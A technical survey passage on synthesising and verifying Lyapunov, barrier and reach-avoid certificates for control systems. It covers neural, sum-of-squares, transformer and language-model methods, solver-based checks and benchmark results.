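*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a counterpart of the reach-while-avoid certificate for random systems, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. If $p$ is the required probability of success, $V$ must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting set and at least $1/(1-p)$ on the unsafe set. Outside the goal, wherever $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, it must also fall on average by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ per step. As before, $V$ cannot keep falling forever, so with probability 1, either the system reaches the goal or $V$ first climbs to $1/(1-p)$. Ville's inequality limits the probability of that climb to $1-p$.

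Žikelić and colleagues trained a neural controller and a neural certificate together on three tasks, with a limit of three hours. They verified success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-variable system with linear dynamics and limited control, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. A simpler procedure, which finds a function that proves arrival and then derives a safety bound from it, gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. In another experiment, they started from poorly trained controllers and found no certificate for any task when the controllers were kept fixed. When training could also adjust the controllers, they verified 96.7% on the two-variable system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

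A 90% chance of success is far below what most safety-critical uses would demand, but higher thresholds are hard to prove. For $p=99.9999\%$, $V$ must rise from 1 on the starting set to a million on the unsafe set. The checker tests the average-fall condition at the points of a grid and adds an allowance for the states in between. This allowance grows with the steepness of $V$, so a steep certificate needs a very fine grid. Scaling $V$ down does not help, because it shrinks the permitted error by the same factor as the slope.

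Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The required climb falls from about a million to $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$, and the condition on the average becomes

$$\ln \mathbb E\!\left[e^{V(f(x,w))}\right]\le V(x)-\varepsilon.$$

In one of their worked examples, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension for a threshold of 99.99%. They also compute tighter bounds on how steep the networks are. With both changes, they verified 99.9999% on four two-variable benchmarks in under three minutes on average. Their own version of the earlier method reached only 80% on the pendulum and on collision avoidance with a 30-minute limit.

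The gains are weaker with more state variables. On two benchmarks with three state variables, Badings and colleagues reached 99.9999% and 99.99%. With four variables, only five of ten runs reached 99.99% within 90 minutes.

For reach-avoid properties too, the certificate conditions themselves need not prevent a proof. Xue (2026) proves in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* that a continuous certificate exists, and even a polynomial one, whenever the true success probability is strictly above the threshold from every starting state. The theorem assumes that the sets are bounded and that the noise spreads out the next state, so that it is always very unlikely to land in a very small region. The multiplying system violates the noise assumption because its next state is always one of two points.

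### Averaging through a neural network

With noise, many states can follow a given state, so a checker compares $V$ at that state with the average of $V$ over all the states that can follow, instead of with $V$ at a single next state. If $V$ and the model are polynomials, this average is also a polynomial, whose coefficients depend on the mean, variance and higher moments of the noise. For a neural network, there is generally no formula for the average. The three neural methods therefore divide the possible noise values into cells and use bound propagation ("How is a candidate checked, and what does the check guarantee?") to bound the network's output over each cell. The sum of these bounds, each weighted by the probability of its cell, is an upper limit on the true average.

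This limit can be too loose to be useful. If the multiplier in the first example is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.25, the average multiplier of $x^2$ is 0.8125, well below 1. But if we treat the whole range as one cell and assume the worst value in it, we get 1.56. Two cells give 1.16 and three give 1.04, so the check still fails. Four cells give 0.98, and the check passes. A certificate whose true average is closer to 1 would need more cells. The checker also has to repeat the calculation for every region of the state space, so the total computation grows with the number of regions times the number of noise cells.

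Averaging over random samples of the noise would be cheaper, and all three groups do this during training. But a sample average can come out below the true one, so it cannot replace the check. (Samples can support a weaker, statistical guarantee, which "What does a certificate prove when the model or the sensing was learned from data?" discusses.)

Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, makes some cells infinitely large, and the network may have no finite bound there. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded. Žikelić and colleagues require it either to be bounded or to have independent components. Mathiesen and colleagues allow Gaussian noise but set $V$ to zero outside the domain of the model. This makes the calculation finite, but a trajectory that jumps from a safe state straight out of the domain then adds nothing to the bound. If leaving the domain is dangerous, a safety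 proof must bound the probability of such jumps separately.

### The noise distribution is an assumption too

The third condition takes an average over a particular distribution, so the proof holds only for that distribution. Suppose the true chance of a rise in the multiplying system is 60% instead of 50%. The average multiplier of $x$ becomes 0.95, so the bound of 10% still holds. The average multiplier of $x^2$ becomes 1.04, so $x^2/100$ is no longer a certificate. Its bound of 1% is false, since the true probability is between about 1.4% and 2%.

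Independence matters just as much. If a single coin toss at the start decides whether every step is a rise or every step is a fall, each step taken alone is still a rise with probability 50%, but the system becomes unsafe half the time. Gusts of wind and sensor faults often show a milder form of this dependence, persisting from one step to the next. An engineer can handle this by adding the persistent quantity to the state, which makes the model larger.

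These assumptions matter most when the guaranteed probability is very high. A guarantee of 99.9999% concerns events that happen once in a million runs, and a noise model fitted to a few thousand measurements contains little evidence about events that rare. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to errors in the system dynamics for future work. A looser certificate can sometimes be the better choice. The function $x/10$ proves its 10% bound whenever the chance of a rise is at most two thirds, even if that chance varies from step to step and depends on earlier steps.

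## How is a certificate found?

The earlier sections took finished certificates, such as $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$ for the pendulum, and checked that they work. To find one automatically, we first choose a *template*, which is a family of functions with adjustable numbers, or parameters. For the linear pendulum model, $\dot x_1=x_2$ and $\dot x_2=-x_1-x_2$, we can use the template

$$V=a x_1^2+b x_1x_2+c x_2^2,$$

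whose Lie derivative is

$$\dot V=-b\,x_1^2+(2a-b-2c)\,x_1x_2+(b-2c)\,x_2^2.$$

The search has to find values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for which $V>0$ and $\dot V<0$ at every state except the origin. Edwards and colleagues write every synthesis problem in this form:

$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall x\in X:\;\phi(x,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\phi$ for the certificate's conditions.

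If we fix the state, this formula reduces to a few simple inequalities for the parameters. At the state $(1,0)$, for example, they are $a>0$ and $b>0$. If we fix the parameters, we only have to check the signs of known functions. The full formula is harder because one choice of parameters must satisfy the inequalities from infinitely many states at once. We also cannot test every parameter value, since there are infinitely many. For polynomials, exact algorithms can decide such formulas, but they become impractical beyond a few variables.

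A certificate's conditions must hold at every state. The two dominant methods for finding one are sum-of-squares programming, which turns this requirement into a condition on the certificate's parameters alone, and counterexample-guided synthesis, which imposes the conditions only at a finite list of states and adds a state where the candidate fails whenever one turns out to be wrong.

### The template limits what can be found

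A search can only find a function that its template contains. Edwards and colleagues introduce their software, Fossil 2.0, with the system

$$\dot x_1=x_2-x_1^3,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1,$$

and a quadratic template. But no quadratic function satisfies the strict condition $\dot V<0$ for this system. At states with $x_1=0$, the template above gives $\dot V=b\,x_2^2$, so $b$ would have to be negative. At states with $x_2=0$, it gives $\dot V=-b\,x_1^2-2a\,x_1^4$, which is positive near the origin if $b$ is negative. The best we can do is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, with $\dot V=-2x_1^4$. This is zero whenever $x_1=0$, so proving convergence also needs LaSalle's principle. With terms of degree four there is a strict certificate, such as

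$$V=x_1^2+x_2^2-\tfrac58x_1^3x_2-\tfrac38x_1x_2^3,$$

which satisfies both Lyapunov conditions on the unit disc.

Raising the degree does not always help. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo studied the system $\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_2$. All its trajectories converge to the origin, but no polynomial $V$ of any degree is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane. Before converging, $x_1$ can grow by a factor exponential in the starting value of $x_2$. $V$ must not rise during this growth, so it must be at least as large at the start as when $x_1$ peaks, and no polynomial grows fast enough in $x_2$ to satisfy this. The non-polynomial function $\ln(1+x_1^2)+x_2^2$ is a Lyapunov function for the system.

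Neural networks are popular templates because they can represent many shapes without anyone choosing a formula in advance. They also include simple polynomials. For example, a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs is a quadratic function.

### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. We used this in the pendulum example, where $x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2=(x_1+\tfrac12x_2)^2+\tfrac34x_2^2$. In sum-of-squares programming, a computer searches for the certificate and these squares together.

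To see how, write the template and its negated Lie derivative with matrices:

$$V=x^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}a&\tfrac b2\\ \tfrac b2&c\end{pmatrix}x,\qquad
-\dot V=x^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}b&\tfrac b2+c-a\\ \tfrac b2+c-a&2c-b\end{pmatrix}x.$$

A quadratic expression of this kind is a sum of squares exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and it is positive away from the origin when all eigenvalues are positive. These conditions involve only $a$, $b$ and $c$, not the unknown state. If we set $a=c=1$, both matrices have only positive eigenvalues exactly when $0<b<1.6$. The function from the first section is the solution with $b=1$.

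The search is also convex, meaning that if two sets of parameters work, so does their average. This is because the matrix entries depend linearly on the parameters, and the average of two matrices without negative eigenvalues has none either. An optimiser therefore can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Problems of this type are called semidefinite programs, and standard software solves them efficiently when they are small. Edwards (2024), in *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*, says the success of this approach started certificate synthesis as a field of research.

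For polynomials of degree four, a longer vector such as $(x_1^2,\,x_1x_2,\,x_2^2)$ replaces $(x_1,x_2)$. Several matrices describe the same polynomial, because $x_1^2x_2^2$ is both the square of $x_1x_2$ and the product of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The program searches all these matrices for one without negative eigenvalues.

Many certificates need their inequalities only on part of the state space. To require $\dot V\le 0$ on the unit disc, the program looks for a second polynomial $s$ such that both $s$ and

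$$-\dot V-s\,(1-x_1^2-x_2^2)$$

are sums of squares. Inside the disc the bracket is non-negative, so $-\dot V$ must be non-negative there. Outside the disc this proves nothing about $\dot V$, and nothing needs proving.

The same trick is harder to apply to the barrier condition, $\dot B<0$ where $B=0$. We could require $-\dot B-\lambda B-\varepsilon$ to be a sum of squares for some polynomial $\lambda$ and some $\varepsilon>0$. But $\lambda$ and $B$ are both unknown and multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex. One solution is to fix $\lambda$ in advance, which restores convexity but rules out some valid barriers. For example, $\lambda=0$ requires $B$ to fall at every state, which is close to Prajna's alternative condition ($\dot B\le0$ everywhere). Searching for a controller and a certificate together causes a similar problem, because their parameters multiply each other in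 the Lie derivative.

Sum-of-squares programming has several other limits:

- It needs polynomial dynamics, so it does not apply directly to the true pendulum equation. Engineers can sometimes rewrite a system to fit. For the pendulum, they can treat $\sin x_1$ and $\cos x_1$ as two extra variables whose squares add up to 1.
- Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, such as $x_1^4x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^4+1-3x_1^2x_2^2$. The method can therefore miss a valid certificate even when the template contains it.
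- A sum of squares can be zero away from the origin, while a Lyapunov function cannot. Programs usually require $V$ to exceed a small multiple of $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which narrows the search further.
- The semidefinite program grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree ("How does the cost grow with the size of the system?").

Numerical error is a more serious problem, because it can make the proof wrong. Semidefinite solvers use rounded arithmetic, so the squares they return add up only approximately to the required polynomial, and a matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have a slightly negative one. When the margin is small, these errors can hide a violation. Edwards and colleagues describe optimisation-based synthesis as generally unsound for this reason. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that checks polynomial candidates with sums of squares.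 The tool accepted certificates for seven of eight systems, but only three of the seven passed a recheck under the exact conditions.

### Learning from counterexamples

In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), a learner proposes a candidate certificate that satisfies the required conditions at finitely many sample states. A verifier then searches the whole domain for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again.

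The learner starts by sampling states, 1,000 of them in Fossil's introductory example. It then needs a number that measures how badly a candidate violates the conditions at the samples. For a Lyapunov function, this loss can be

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{d}\Big[m\big(-V(d)\big)+m\big(\dot V(d)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ samples and $m$ is an increasing function. The loss is high when $V$ is negative or $\dot V$ is positive. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes the parameters step by step to reduce it. Other certificates have one such term for each condition. For a barrier certificate, the terms penalise positive values of $B$ on starting states, negative values on unsafe states, and positive values of $\dot B$ where $B=0$. Random samples almost never satisfy $B=0$ exactly, so Edwards and colleagues use the samples in a thin band around it.

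Suppose the loop's first candidate for the linear pendulum is $(a,b,c)=(1,0,1)$, so $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $\dot V=-2x_2^2$. The derivative is negative wherever the velocity $x_2$ is not zero. A random sample almost never has a velocity of exactly zero, so the candidate passes at every sample.

The verifier receives the negation of the Lyapunov conditions:

$$\exists\,x\neq 0:\quad V(x)\le 0\;\;\text{or}\;\;\dot V(x)\ge 0.$$

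An SMT solver can return the state $(1,0)$, where $\dot V=0$. The learner adds this counterexample to the samples. At this state the template gives $\dot V=-b$, so the condition $\dot V<0$ now requires $b>0$. Suppose retraining produces $(1,1,1)$. Then $\dot V=-V$, which is negative away from the origin because $V$ is positive there. The solver reports that no violating state exists, and the search ends with the certificate from the first section.

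Retraining could also make $b$ too large. With $b=1.8$, the solver might return $(1,-2)$, where $\dot V=1$. At this state the template gives $\dot V=5b-4a-4c$, so for $a=c=1$ the condition $\dot V<0$ requires $b<1.6$. Together, the two counterexamples restrict $b$ to $0<b<1.6$, the same range derived from the matrices, so in this small problem no other state narrows it further.

With the common choice $m(z)=\max(0,z)$, the first counterexample adds nothing to the loss, because $\dot V$ is exactly zero there, so training would not change $b$. Edwards and colleagues suggest smoother choices such as softplus, $m(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$, which still has a positive slope at zero and so pushes $b$ upwards. Softplus also gives a lower loss to candidates that satisfy the conditions with some margin.

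Fossil extends this basic loop in several ways. One counterexample among a thousand samples has little effect on the loss, so the program adds random points around it. It also follows the gradient from the counterexample to states where the violation is worse, and adds those. Before each check, it rounds the network's coefficients, because tiny or awkward numbers slow the solver. Rounding can't make an accepted certificate wrong, since the solver checks the rounded function. For Lyapunov functions, the program can build some conditions into the template. A network of squared neurons without constant terms is zero at the origin, and positive output weights keep it from going negative.

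This loop is not guaranteed to end. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so training can fail even when the template contains a certificate, and each new candidate can fail at a new state. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, address this by using a template that makes the learner's problem convex. Each counterexample then cuts away part of the remaining parameter space, as $(1,0)$ cut away every $b\le0$. The learner always picks a central point of what remains, so each cut removes a substantial part. They prove that the search succeeds in finitely many steps if the valid parameters fill a region of full dimension rather than, say, a line. The method covers a class of discrete-time systems with switching, and their examples include one with a neural controller. The guarantee relies on a template that is less flexible than a general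 neural network.

### How well does Fossil 2.0 work?

Edwards and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 in 2023 on benchmarks covering all seven properties from their framework. They count 26 benchmarks, but their results table lists 25. Of those listed, 16 have two state variables, eight have three, and one has eight. The hidden layers have between 4 and 16 neurons. They ran each benchmark with ten random seeds, which changed the initial network and the samples. A run counted as a failure if it found no certificate within 25 rounds, or 100 rounds for the properties that need two functions.

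Synthesis succeeded on all ten seeds for 17 of the 25 benchmarks, and on 50% to 90% of seeds for the rest. Successful runs usually took seconds, and the slowest took just under five minutes. The share of time spent on training and verification varied widely. On one problem with three variables, training took 0.03 seconds on average out of a total of 39, so verification took nearly all the time. On the problem with eight variables, training took more than half of the time.

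The 50% result came from the problem with two separate starting discs. According to Edwards and colleagues, its dynamics have no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole state space, and a region of attraction that covers both discs must not become too wide.

Many of the neural certificates in these tests are simpler than a reader might expect. In 13 of the 25 benchmarks, every network is a polynomial of degree one or two, because its neurons only square their inputs or leave them unchanged. The barrier for the eight-variable problem is linear. These problems show that the loop works across many properties, but they are weaker evidence that it can train complicated functions.

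Fossil 1.0, released in 2021, could synthesise only Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. Edwards and colleagues compared the two versions on four problems, using the same networks for both. The table gives the success rate over ten runs and the average time of the successful runs.

| Problem | Hidden layers | Fossil 1.0 | Fossil 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, non-polynomial system | 5 squared neurons | 100%, 0.21 s | 100%, 0.16 s |
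| Stability, polynomial system | 5 squared neurons | 90%, 11.7 s | 100%, 4.8 s |
| Safety, first problem | 10 linear neurons | 40%, 1.0 s | 100%, 0.27 s |
| Safety, second problem | two layers of 10 sigmoid neurons | 50%, 102 s | 100%, 14 s |

The gains are largest for barriers, and the authors attribute them to a better loss, better use of counterexamples and faster code. The choice of template also matters. In the paper on the software, the same authors repeat the first safety problem with five sigmoid neurons. Fossil 1.0 succeeds in only one run out of ten, while Fossil 2.0 again succeeds in all ten but takes 7 seconds on average.

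These are the developers' own results, and users have to choose the network's size and activation functions. Later tests by other groups found much lower success rates. Cao and colleagues, who include one of Fossil's developers, ran Fossil on 49 systems with a limit of 40 minutes each. It verified eight under its own conditions, and five of those held under the exact conditions. The high rates from 2023 are therefore better evidence that Fossil is reliable on suitable problems with a suitable template than that users should expect similar rates on new systems.

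### Letting a model write the formula

CEGIS with a fixed template requires someone to choose the template. Several newer methods generate the whole formula, including its structure. A separate check follows, so the generator doesn't need to be reliable.

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function. Training requires many solved examples, and no general method exists for producing the solutions. They therefore worked backwards, picking a random function $V$ and then constructing a system for which $V$ is a Lyapunov function.

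Because $\dot V=\nabla V\cdot f$, only the part of the motion along the gradient $\nabla V$ affects $\dot V$. The construction starts with $-\nabla V$, which makes $V$ fall, and multiplies each component by a random non-negative function. It then adds a random motion perpendicular to the gradient, which leaves $\dot V$ unchanged. For example, if $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$, then $-\nabla V=(-2x_1,-2x_2)$. Multiplying the first component by $\tfrac12x_1^2$ and the second by 0 gives $(-x_1^3,0)$, and adding the perpendicular motion $(x_2,-x_1)$ gives the system from Fossil's introduction. As in this example, the construction guarantees only $\dot V\le0$, which proves that the state stays near the equilibrium but not, by itself, that it converges.

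A network trained this way might only learn to undo the construction. To test for this, Alfarano and colleagues generated random polynomial systems directly and kept those that a sum-of-squares program could solve. The transformer found a Lyapunov function for 73% of them. Adding 300 examples solved by sum-of-squares methods to the million training examples raised this to 83%. They also gave 25 first-year master's students three similar problems each, with 30 minutes in total. The students solved 9% of their problems, and the model solved 84% of the set from which those problems came.

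A harder test used random systems that no program had solved beforehand. The table shows the share of these systems for which each method found a Lyapunov function. LyZNet is another tool that trains neural networks and checks them with a solver.

| Random systems | Sum of squares | Fossil 2.0 | LyZNet | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 variables | 1.1% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
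| Polynomial, 2 to 5 variables | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 variables | not applicable | 1.0% | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Many of the test systems probably have no Lyapunov function, so the low percentages don't mean that the transformer failed on 90% of solvable problems. Alfarano and colleagues removed the systems that are obviously unstable near the equilibrium, but nobody knows how many of the rest have no Lyapunov function. They also note that the comparison with Fossil and LyZNet is uneven, because those tools search for functions that are valid in a bounded region, while the transformer searches for functions that are valid everywhere. For non-polynomial systems, however, the solver-based check of the transformer's answers covers only a ball around the origin.

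The transformer can generate up to 50 guesses per system, and only one has to pass. Generating and checking guesses took about 14 seconds per polynomial system on average, compared with 935 seconds for the sum-of-squares program. Guesses that pass can also serve as new training data. The model's success rate on new random systems with up to five variables rose from 9.6% to 11.9% after it was trained on 1,000 of them.

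Reinforcement learning can search for a certificate without solved examples. A program generates formulas, receives a reward for those that come closer to meeting the conditions, and gradually generates more like them. Zou and colleagues applied this idea to Lyapunov functions in 2025. When Cao and colleagues tested the method on seven systems, it verified one under its own conditions and none under the exact conditions. This is weak evidence against the approach because the test was small and was run by the developers of a competing method.

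### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model needs no special training to find certificates, because its training data already includes a great deal of mathematics. *BarrierBench* tests this on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model has to find a controller as well as a barrier certificate.

Taheri, Taban, Soudjani and Trivedi, who built the benchmark, put the language model in a loop much like CEGIS. The program first looks for a similar solved problem in a database and shows it to the model as an example. The model writes a candidate formula, which the program tests at 5,000 sample states and then passes to an SMT solver. If the check fails, the model receives the violated conditions and any counterexamples. It first adjusts the coefficients and later changes the structure of the formula. After four corrections, it starts again with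 a new structure, up to five times in all.

With this loop, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. ChatGPT-4o solved 46 with the loop and 17 without it. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 came on the first attempt, 14 came from corrections to the first structure, and 27 needed at least one more structure. The paper concludes that language models cannot design certificates reliably without this support. That conclusion applies to models from 2024 and 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

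The 90% figure also depends on how hard the problems are. One of the examples in the paper is a two-variable, discrete-time system that simplifies to

$$x_1\mapsto-0.01\,x_2,\qquad x_2\mapsto 0.01\,x_1.$$

Each step shrinks the distance from the origin by a factor of 100, so any circle around the origin that separates the starting set from the unsafe set gives a valid barrier. The model returned the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=0.5$. The result is also harder to interpret because the program stores each certificate it verifies in a database and can show it to the model for a later, similar problem. Part of the gain over a single prompt may therefore reflect similarities within the benchmark.

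In *SLyM* (2026), a language model proposes the structure of a Lyapunov function and an optimiser finds its coefficients. This division is sensible because gradient methods adjust numbers well but can't easily decide whether a formula should contain a logarithm. The paper reports better results than neural, sum-of-squares and generative methods on all its benchmarks, including non-polynomial systems. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) uses symbolic regression, which searches over formulas without a fixed structure.

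A free choice of formula also makes verification harder. The ten problems that Claude failed to solve in *BarrierBench* are all highly nonlinear, and some combine trigonometric and exponential terms in complicated ways. Sometimes Claude found no suitable candidate, and sometimes the SMT solvers timed out or could not decide whether the candidate was valid. Cao and colleagues later solved eight of the ten with a language model that could also write formal proofs for conditions the solvers could not settle.

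## How is a candidate checked, and what does the check guarantee?

A search that learns from samples, such as CEGIS, produces a candidate that satisfies every condition at the sampled states, but this doesn't prove that the conditions hold elsewhere. In the last section, $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$ passed at every random sample although it fails wherever the velocity is zero. A violation can also lie in a small region between samples, and adding variables leaves more space between them. LLM2Cert, the system built by Cao and colleagues, first tests each candidate at 5,000 states. In a model with ten variables, a grid of that size would have only two or three points along each axis. One failure is enough to reject the candidate, but passing doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold at untested states, so a formal check follows.

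A formal check has to cover every state. Edwards and colleagues give a small example, a neural network with two neurons:

$$g(x)=\tanh(2-2x)-3\tanh(1-x)+\tfrac32.$$

We can use calculus to check whether $g(x)$ is negative for any $x\ge 0$. The slope of $g$ is positive everywhere, so its lowest value on this range is $g(0)\approx 0.18$, and $g(x)$ is never negative there. Real certificates have more variables and many more neurons, so the checker needs a method that works without this kind of insight.

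### SMT solvers

An SMT solver searches for a solution of the negated conditions. If it returns "unsat", no solution exists and the certificate is valid. Z3, one of the two solvers that Edwards and colleagues use, gives exact answers for polynomials, but this can require a great deal of computation. If formulas may contain a sine, no algorithm can give an exact answer in every case.

The other solver, dReal, also accepts sines, exponentials and the activation functions of neural networks, because it answers a slightly easier question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, set out the theory behind it. The user picks a small number $\delta>0$, and the solver returns one of two answers:

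- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that a weakened formula has a solution. The weakening loosens every condition by $\delta$, so that $x=0$ becomes $|x|\le\delta$ and $\dot V\ge 0$ becomes $\dot V\ge-\delta$.

Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so a true violation always leads to "δ-sat", and "unsat" proves that no violation exists. But "δ-sat" may come from a state that solves only the weakened formula and is not a true violation. If only the weakened formula has a solution, the solver may return either answer.

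Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable when every variable has finite bounds. On a bounded domain, we can compute a grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than $\delta/4$ between a state and the nearest grid point. We can then settle the question by evaluating the functions accurately enough at these finitely many points. The problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions, so the worst-case running time can grow exponentially.

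In practice dReal works with boxes instead of a fixed grid. It bounds each expression over a box, discards boxes that cannot contain a solution and splits the others. For example, when $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\tanh(2-2x)$ is at least 0 and $\tanh(1-x)$ is at most 0.76, which gives only $g\ge-0.78$. This bound is weak because it combines the lowest value of one term with the highest value of the other, which occur at different $x$. Splitting the interval gives lower bounds of $-0.02$ on $[0,0.5]$ and 0.11 on $[0.5,1]$. Splitting $[0,0.5]$ again gives 0.12 and 0.36. For $x\ge1$, a single lower bound of 0.5 holds without splitting. These four pieces together prove that $g$ is never negative.

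Spurious violations are unavoidable for Lyapunov functions. In the linear pendulum model, $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$ has $\dot V=-V$. With $\delta=0.001$, any state where $V$ is below 0.001 satisfies the weakened condition $\dot V\ge-0.001$, so dReal may report it as a violation although $V$ is falling there. A smaller $\delta$ shrinks this region around the equilibrium but cannot remove it, because $\dot V$ must approach zero there. The pendulum's barrier certificate avoids this problem. Its derivative is $-2$ on the boundary, so the weakened formula has no solution and dReal must return "unsat".

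Engineers can test a reported violation by evaluating the original conditions at that state, which is far easier than the search. Cao and colleagues reject a candidate only if this test confirms the violation, and otherwise treat the "δ-sat" result as inconclusive. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extend δ-decision procedures to the whole synthesis problem, in which the solver must also find the certificate's parameters.

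### What a relaxed check proves

A common remedy for spurious violations is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check. Fossil 2.0 does this in its introductory Lyapunov example, with a radius of 0.01. For the pendulum with $\delta=0.001$, a radius of 0.05 is enough, because $\dot V\le-0.00125$ outside that ball and the weakened formula therefore has no solution.

This check shows that the pendulum eventually comes within about 0.087 of rest and stays there, because the smallest level set of $V$ that contains the excluded ball extends that far. It doesn't prove convergence, because it doesn't establish how the pendulum moves inside that level set. For example, if a system's distance $r$ from its equilibrium follows $\dot r=r(1-200r)$, the equilibrium is unstable and the distance settles at 0.005. But $V=r^2$ falls wherever $r$ is above 0.005, so it passes every check that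 excludes a ball of radius 0.01.

In many applications an error of this size doesn't matter, and engineers can often close the gap by separately studying the linear approximation near the equilibrium. The statement of the guarantee should then include what the check covered. Cao and colleagues also list studies that replaced sines and exponentials with Taylor polynomials. A proof for the polynomial model applies to the original model only if the check also bounds the approximation error.

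### Mixed-integer programming

Networks of ReLU neurons allow a different check. A ReLU neuron outputs $y=\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly with the help of a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$, and $a=0$ forces $y=0$. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then search for the lowest value of a certificate condition over all states and switch settings. If this value is positive, the condition holds everywhere.

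A network with two layers of 64 neurons has 128 switches, which can have up to $2^{128}$ combined settings. The solver can usually rule out most of these in groups, but the problem is NP-complete. The method also needs conditions that become linear once the switches are fixed. The network and its gradient do, but the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient by the model's equations. Unless the model is simple, these products need linear upper and lower bounds before the solver can handle them.

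Numerical error is another weakness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. They cite earlier work that exploited numerical problems in a mixed-integer solver to make a verifier return a wrong result.

### Bound propagation

The boxes in the SMT example lost information because they kept only the lowest and highest values of each term. *Linear bound propagation* instead encloses each quantity between two linear functions of the state. On $[0,1]$, each $\tanh$ term in $g$ lies above its chord and below its tangents. Replacing the first term by its chord and the second by its tangent at the midpoint gives $g\ge-0.10$ on the whole interval, compared with the box's lower bound of $-0.78$. If we split the interval once, both halves pass the check.

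Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended this technique to conditions that involve a network's gradient. They verify control barrier functions, which show that at every allowed state some available control action keeps the system safe. With $h\ge0$ on the safe side, the main condition is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\max_{u}\,\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u+h(x)\ge0$$

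wherever $h(x)\ge 0$. Here $f$ is the motion without control, and $g$ now describes the effect of the control input $u$. The method also has to show that $h$ is negative at every unsafe state.

The method first computes linear bounds on the network's value $h$ over a small region of states. It does this by enclosing each activation function between two lines and combining these bounds layer by layer. The gradient is harder to bound because, by the chain rule, it is a product of matrices, one for each layer, whose entries depend on the slopes of the activation functions. The method also encloses these slopes between lines, but a product of two linear functions is not linear.

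McCormick bounds, a standard tool from optimisation, deal with the products. If $a\ge a_L$ and $b\ge b_L$, then $(a-a_L)(b-b_L)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

$$ab\ge a_L\,b+b_L\,a-a_L\,b_L,$$

and the right-hand side is linear in $a$ and $b$. The upper ends of the two ranges give another lower bound, and Vertovec and colleagues take the average of the two. This average is below the true product by at most half the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

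The model's equations also need linear bounds. The method replaces $f$ and $g$ with their first-order Taylor expansions and adds a bound on the remainder, which makes this step sound. It then applies McCormick bounds to the product of the gradient and the model. The result is a linear function that lies below the left-hand side of the condition throughout the region.

The regions are *simplices*, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function takes its lowest value over a simplex at a corner, so with $n$ state variables the method only needs to evaluate it at $n+1$ points. If the lower bound is non-negative, the condition holds on the whole simplex. If the bounds in the opposite direction prove a violation, the candidate is wrong. This violation is genuine, whereas one reported by a "δ-sat" answer may not be. Otherwise the method cuts the simplex in two across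 its longest edge and tries again. Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the condition couples several state variables, which makes it hard to choose a good direction to split a box.

The method was tested on six systems with trained $\tanh$ networks, and dReal was given the same networks. Each row of the table shows a different system.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
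|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
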